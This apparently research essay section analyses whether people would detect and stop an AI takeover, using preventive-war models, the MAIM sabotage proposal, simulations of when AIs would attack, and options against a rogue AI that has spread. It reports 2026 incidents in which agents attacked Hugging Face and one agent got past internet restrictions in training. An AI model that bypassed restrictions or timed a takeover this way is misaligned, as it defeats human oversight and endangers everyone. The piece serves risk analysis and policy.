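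How long that step takes depends on how people have divided the resources. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. An AI from one supplier would then have to win over or defeat the other suppliers' systems before it could use the whole force. That would take longer and involve more witnesses than misusing a force it already ran.

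## What people do once they have noticed

Premise 4 is that people who recognise a build-up would respond effectively. In the early 1960s, American officials knew that China was working on a nuclear bomb and, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, seriously considered crippling the programme. They did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### When a secret build-up is worth attacking

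In political science, a preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. The usual explanation for such wars is a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to treat its neighbour fairly once it is stronger, but nothing will hold it to the promise, so the neighbour may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, changed one assumption of this theory. Earlier work treated a state's rise as something that happened to it, usually through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, which threats can deter. If opponents could see every such decision, the prospect of a preventive war would deter the rising state and there would be peace. But a state that can arm in secret may hope to finish its weapons before anyone can stop it. Its opponent knows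 this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

A simplified version with invented figures shows how both sides can go wrong. Suppose that a defender loses L if its rival finishes arming, that a preventive attack costs the defender C, and that b is the defender's estimate of the chance that the rival is arming. Attacking is worthwhile when:

b × L > C

With L at 100 and C at 20, the defender should attack if b is above 20 per cent.

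The rival gains 100 if it finishes arming, loses 50 if the defender attacks, and spends 10 on the work. Let q be the chance that the work produces proof before it is complete. If the defender attacks only when it has proof, arming is worth on average:

100(1 − q) − 50q − 10

This is negative when q is above 60 per cent. The rival then does not arm and the defender has no reason to attack, so even imperfect detection can keep the peace.

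When q is below 60 per cent, neither side can settle on a fixed rule. If the rival never armed, the defender would stop attacking without proof, and the rival would then start to arm. With q at 50 per cent, the only stable pattern is for the rival to arm at random a third of the time and for a defender without proof to attack at random 60 per cent of the time.

| What happens | Approximate chance |
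|---|---|
| The rival arms and the defender attacks | 27% |
| The rival arms and gets away with it | 7% |
| The rival does not arm, but the defender attacks anyway | 40% |
| The rival does not arm and there is peace | 27% |

Missed threats and mistaken wars come from the same uncertainty, and in this example most of the wars are mistaken. If the defender loses 10 instead of 20 by attacking, the rival arms only 18 per cent of the time, but the chance of a mistaken war rises to 49 per cent. Debs and Monteiro reach the same result in their own model and illustrate it with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States attacked partly over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

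Uncertainty does not always push states towards war. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states don't know how power will shift, so they estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in older models, which assume states know how power will shift. People unsure how strong an AI is becoming might likewise wait for better information, and the delay would help the AI.

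### An AI as the rising power

The rule for when to attack a rival state also applies readily to switching off an AI. Switching off a model does far less harm than a war, and losing control of the world would be far worse than losing influence to a rival state. If a takeover were a thousand times as bad as retiring a useful model, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a takeover would be enough to justify switching the model off. People who followed this rule would switch off many harmless systems and almost never miss a dangerous one.

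The people who bear C do not bear all of L. A developer that retires its best model loses all the income from it, while a takeover would harm everyone. If the developer counted only a hundredth of the total harm, it would wait until its suspicion reached 10 per cent, and so might act too late even if it had estimated the danger correctly.

Deterrence carries over less well to an AI, because it works only on a rival with something to lose, and an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has very little to lose. If the rival's loss of 50 in the example falls to zero, arming is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 90 per cent, instead of 60.

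A state also has territory, so its enemies know where to attack, and a successful strike on its factories can set it back for years. Copies of an AI could be anywhere, and if people stop an AI, its developer may train a similar one within months. But people can read an AI's records and test copies of it, which no government can do to a rival state. They would have much better evidence than the United States had about Iraq, at least while the AI remained on its developer's machines.

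### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the logic of prevention to AI projects. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive it.

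One proposed ladder of responses starts with spying, then moves to covert interference that makes training fail or give poor results, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to physical attacks. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They also claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, because sabotage is much easier than protection. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government should therefore expect to lose its project if even one rival finds the risk unacceptable.

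To keep this stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also want inspections so that states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. AI inspectors might one day report whether a site is following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Mazarr doubts nearly every step of this. He and two colleagues at RAND argue that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They see no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack, and they think intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence quickly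 might also be able to block the attack. Mazarr fears a hair-trigger balance in which both sides watch for a threshold that neither can identify.

Mazarr adds that the Cold War comparison is backwards, because nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, while MAIM rests on a constant threat to attack first. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single advance gives one state absolute power. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack, good intelligence, continued investment in AI and a society that can withstand disruption.

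His criticism of the threat is strongest at the top of the ladder, because the lower steps don't require a state to hit hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. But covert sabotage is a weak deterrent if the victim can't tell that it has happened. Training runs are hard to predict and sometimes fail for innocent reasons, so the victim can mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure.

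Foreign governments would also be watching a misaligned AI, with strong motives of their own. An AI that gains strength openly with its owners' approval has little to fear from them, but a rival government could attack the project because of its size, whatever that government believed about the AI's aims. Sabotage between states is much less useful against an AI that has left its developer, because the targets in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan are large sites with known addresses and owners, and the plan's threats work on governments that want to survive.

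The two strategies also differ on how easy it should be to turn AI off. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and harden American AI infrastructure so that no enemy could destroy it in a surprise attack. If a misaligned AI ran on that infrastructure, people would have given it some of the protection it would otherwise have to build in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable, and they mention an off-switch that several states would control jointly. A joint switch would work better against a misaligned AI, but Mazarr's approach would work better if the greater danger is a war between states over AI.

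### Whether early failures would put people on guard

A warning shot, an alarming AI incident short of catastrophe, might persuade people to prepare before a more capable AI attacked. The argument for expecting one is that it is very hard to judge when to attack, so some AIs would judge badly, and the most overconfident would attack first.

One simulation from the online debate about AI risk models a thousand AIs that all plan a takeover and all need ten years to prepare. Each AI estimates this time separately. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve years. The first attack most often comes after a little under four years, long before the attacker is ready. With only ten AIs, it most often comes after about seven and a half years, and in nearly every run it still comes too early.

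In another version, developers release steadily better models over five years, and the preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one. Half of the first attacks come within 1.7 years, typically from an early model that should have waited more than seven years longer. The AIs win only when even overconfident early models expect a very long wait. For example, if models appear over fifty years and the first ones need a century to prepare, a later model with better judgement can be ready before the others attack.

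The more independent judgements there are, the more likely it is that some AI attacks too soon. Since each estimate is as likely to be too long as too short, the chance that none attacks too soon is one in eight with three AIs and about one in a thousand with ten. But a thousand copies of one model might all make nearly the same estimate, which would count as one judgement. The simulation also assumes that every AI wants control and is willing to strike. A cautious AI that knew its estimate might be wrong would wait longer, but avoiding an early attack would require all the others to be equally cautious.

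Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, doubt that early failures would help much. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so weaker systems may never do anything unmistakably alarming. Each escape attempt would be only slightly more competent than the last, and people would get used to them. They also think a superintelligence would not fail, so any disaster that served as a warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world needed better AI quickly to defend itself.

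They also point to the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and fix the design, and six of the seven later moon-landing missions succeeded. They say AI developers cannot trace a fault in this way and instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face got further than this criticism suggests, since they reconstructed what the agents did from the agents' written reasoning, but they did not fully agree about why the agents had done it.

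### What a useful warning needs

Another piece lists eight conditions a warning shot should meet to prompt an effective response. The table gives them, with a rough judgement of how well the attack on Hugging Face meets each one.

| Condition | Question | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Will such an event happen at all? | It did |
| Timely | Does it come while a response can still work? | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
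| Visceral | Does it make a strong impression? | Weakly, because it hardly touched daily life |
| Sudden | Do people experience it as a single moment? | Partly; the attack took three days, but the details took weeks |
| Unexpected | Does it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Probably more outside the AI field than within it |
| Attribution | Do people see that AI caused it? | Yes |
| Backlash | Does it turn people against further development? | Among some, including heads of AI companies |
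| Response availability | Is a policy ready, with supporters in a position to push it? | Partly |

Past disasters have often lacked one of these conditions. COVID-19 was about as visceral as a disaster can be, with roughly 15 to 35 million excess deaths, but governments have done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. Attribution also failed, because nobody has settled where the virus came from. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the possibility of a laboratory leak did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. An AI-designed disease might be just as hard to trace, and doctors would probably be using AI to fight it, which would weaken any backlash.

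Two cyberattacks suggest that people respond more strongly to disruption of ordinary life than to technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company halted the pipeline and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and drivers queued for petrol along the East Coast. The White House became involved within days.

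Military uses of AI have spread with little backlash, partly because armies value them and partly because each step was small. Police drones that dropped tear gas caused regional outrage in 2018 and 2024 but no lasting change. Ukraine has captured a position using only unmanned machines, which many people saw as a way to save soldiers' lives.

Shocks can also produce a strong response aimed at the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, organised by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a small AI disaster could lead to strict limits on AI, provided that people in government already wanted such limits and had prepared them.

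How much early failures help depends on whether incidents add up or people get used to them. If each of the eight conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, a single incident has about a 17 per cent chance of bringing about an effective response. If ten incidents each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 84 per cent. If each incident instead halved the chance for the next, the overall chance would level off at about 30 per cent, however many incidents followed.

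### The responses of 2026

The year's incidents led companies to act quickly against particular systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

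OpenAI went further in September. An agent in training had got past a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

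The companies accepted these costs before anyone outside had suffered a catastrophe, which counts against the claim that people would do nothing. But the pauses were short and applied only to the companies that made them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic went on training new models. Retiring or delaying a model keeps it from doing harm, but leaves in place the methods and commercial pressures that produced it.

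Stopping the dangerous models that staff catch does less over several generations than also making such models rarer. Suppose that each new model has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous hidden aim and that staff catch and stop 80 per cent of such models. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one slips through is about 18 per cent. If a change in training or regulation cut the 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

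A general slowdown has had less success. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should pace development. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), although Meta had delayed a model.

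On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press called it a plan to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On the same day Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). A few days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, which might at least reduce the risk that one country mistakes a runaway AI for an attack by the other.

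People who noticed a problem usually stopped the system, while governments mostly relied on agreement and persuasion. Those responses are enough for premise 4 if the AI is still on its developer's computers and the developer has recognised the danger. They would be less effective against an AI that several companies use, or one whose successors would have the same aims. The incidents involved agents trying to pass tests and get round restrictions, so people could respond much more strongly to a known attempt to take control.

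### Stopping an AI that has spread

Retiring a model works only where its developer or its users control every running copy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that had spread across the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He chose three options with worldwide reach and left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

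The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where the electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics over a wide area. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much damage this would do to modern computers, since a metal-sided building without windows can weaken the pulse tenfold. The pulse would probably cripple power grids that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

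Governments could try to shut down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. They could disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, or the physical connections. Many companies share control of the traffic system, several of them outside the United States. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the central servers for names are American, but stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the ten to twenty busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables might disrupt most traffic, but smaller routes, satellites and private networks would remain.

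Even a complete shutdown would not remove any copies of the AI. It would also disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies, and people would lose their usual means of organising a response.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release special-purpose AI programs. Some would spread and use up computing power before the rogue AI could, and others would find and delete it. He considers this option more precise than the other two but speculative, and the programs might get out of control themselves. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He also concludes that countries should plan together before a crisis and that prevention matters most.

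These findings apply to the worst case. Vermeer assumes that the AI is or soon will be all over the world and can keep running without human maintenance. An AI that depended on a few hundred rented machines would be far more vulnerable to the local measures he set aside. But it could survive if people missed some of its copies. If they had a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each copy, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding all of 100 copies and almost no chance of finding all of 10,000.

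Copies can also multiply while people remove them. If owners deleted half of the copies each day and each remaining copy made one more, the number would never fall. Limiting computing power would slow the copying, which helps even if it removes no copies. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a digital authorisation, so that people could shut off known chips remotely. The system would not affect older chips or stop an AI whose apparent owner was a customer in good standing.

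Responders would also have to know who or what was attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants acted as senior national security officials advising the president. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A government that wrongly blamed a foreign state might retaliate and lose the cooperation it needed to find the AI's copies.

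### Why a larger margin leaves less time

The stronger an AI is when people start to respond, the longer they need to weaken it and the sooner they must begin. Suppose that an attempt takes 14 days and works only if the AI keeps at least 100 units of resources throughout. Once people respond, they reduce its stock S at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a day. To stop the attempt, they have to begin within this many days of its start:

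14 − ln(S/100)/0.1

| Stock at the start | Latest day on which a response can begin |
|---|---|
| 100 units | 14.0 |
| 150 units | 9.9 |
| 200 units | 7.1 |
| 300 units | 3.0 |
| 400 units | 0.1 |

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations nine days after the agents' attack began. With these invented figures, a response starting that late would stop an AI with 150 units but not one with 200. To stop an AI with 300 units, people would need to recognise its attempt and respond within three days.

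A faster response partly makes up for a late one. If people could reduce the AI's stock by 20 per cent a day, they would have about eight and a half days, instead of three, to begin acting against a stock of 300 units. Reaching that rate would depend on preparation, such as knowing which suppliers to call, having the legal power to disconnect machines and being able to run power stations without the AI.
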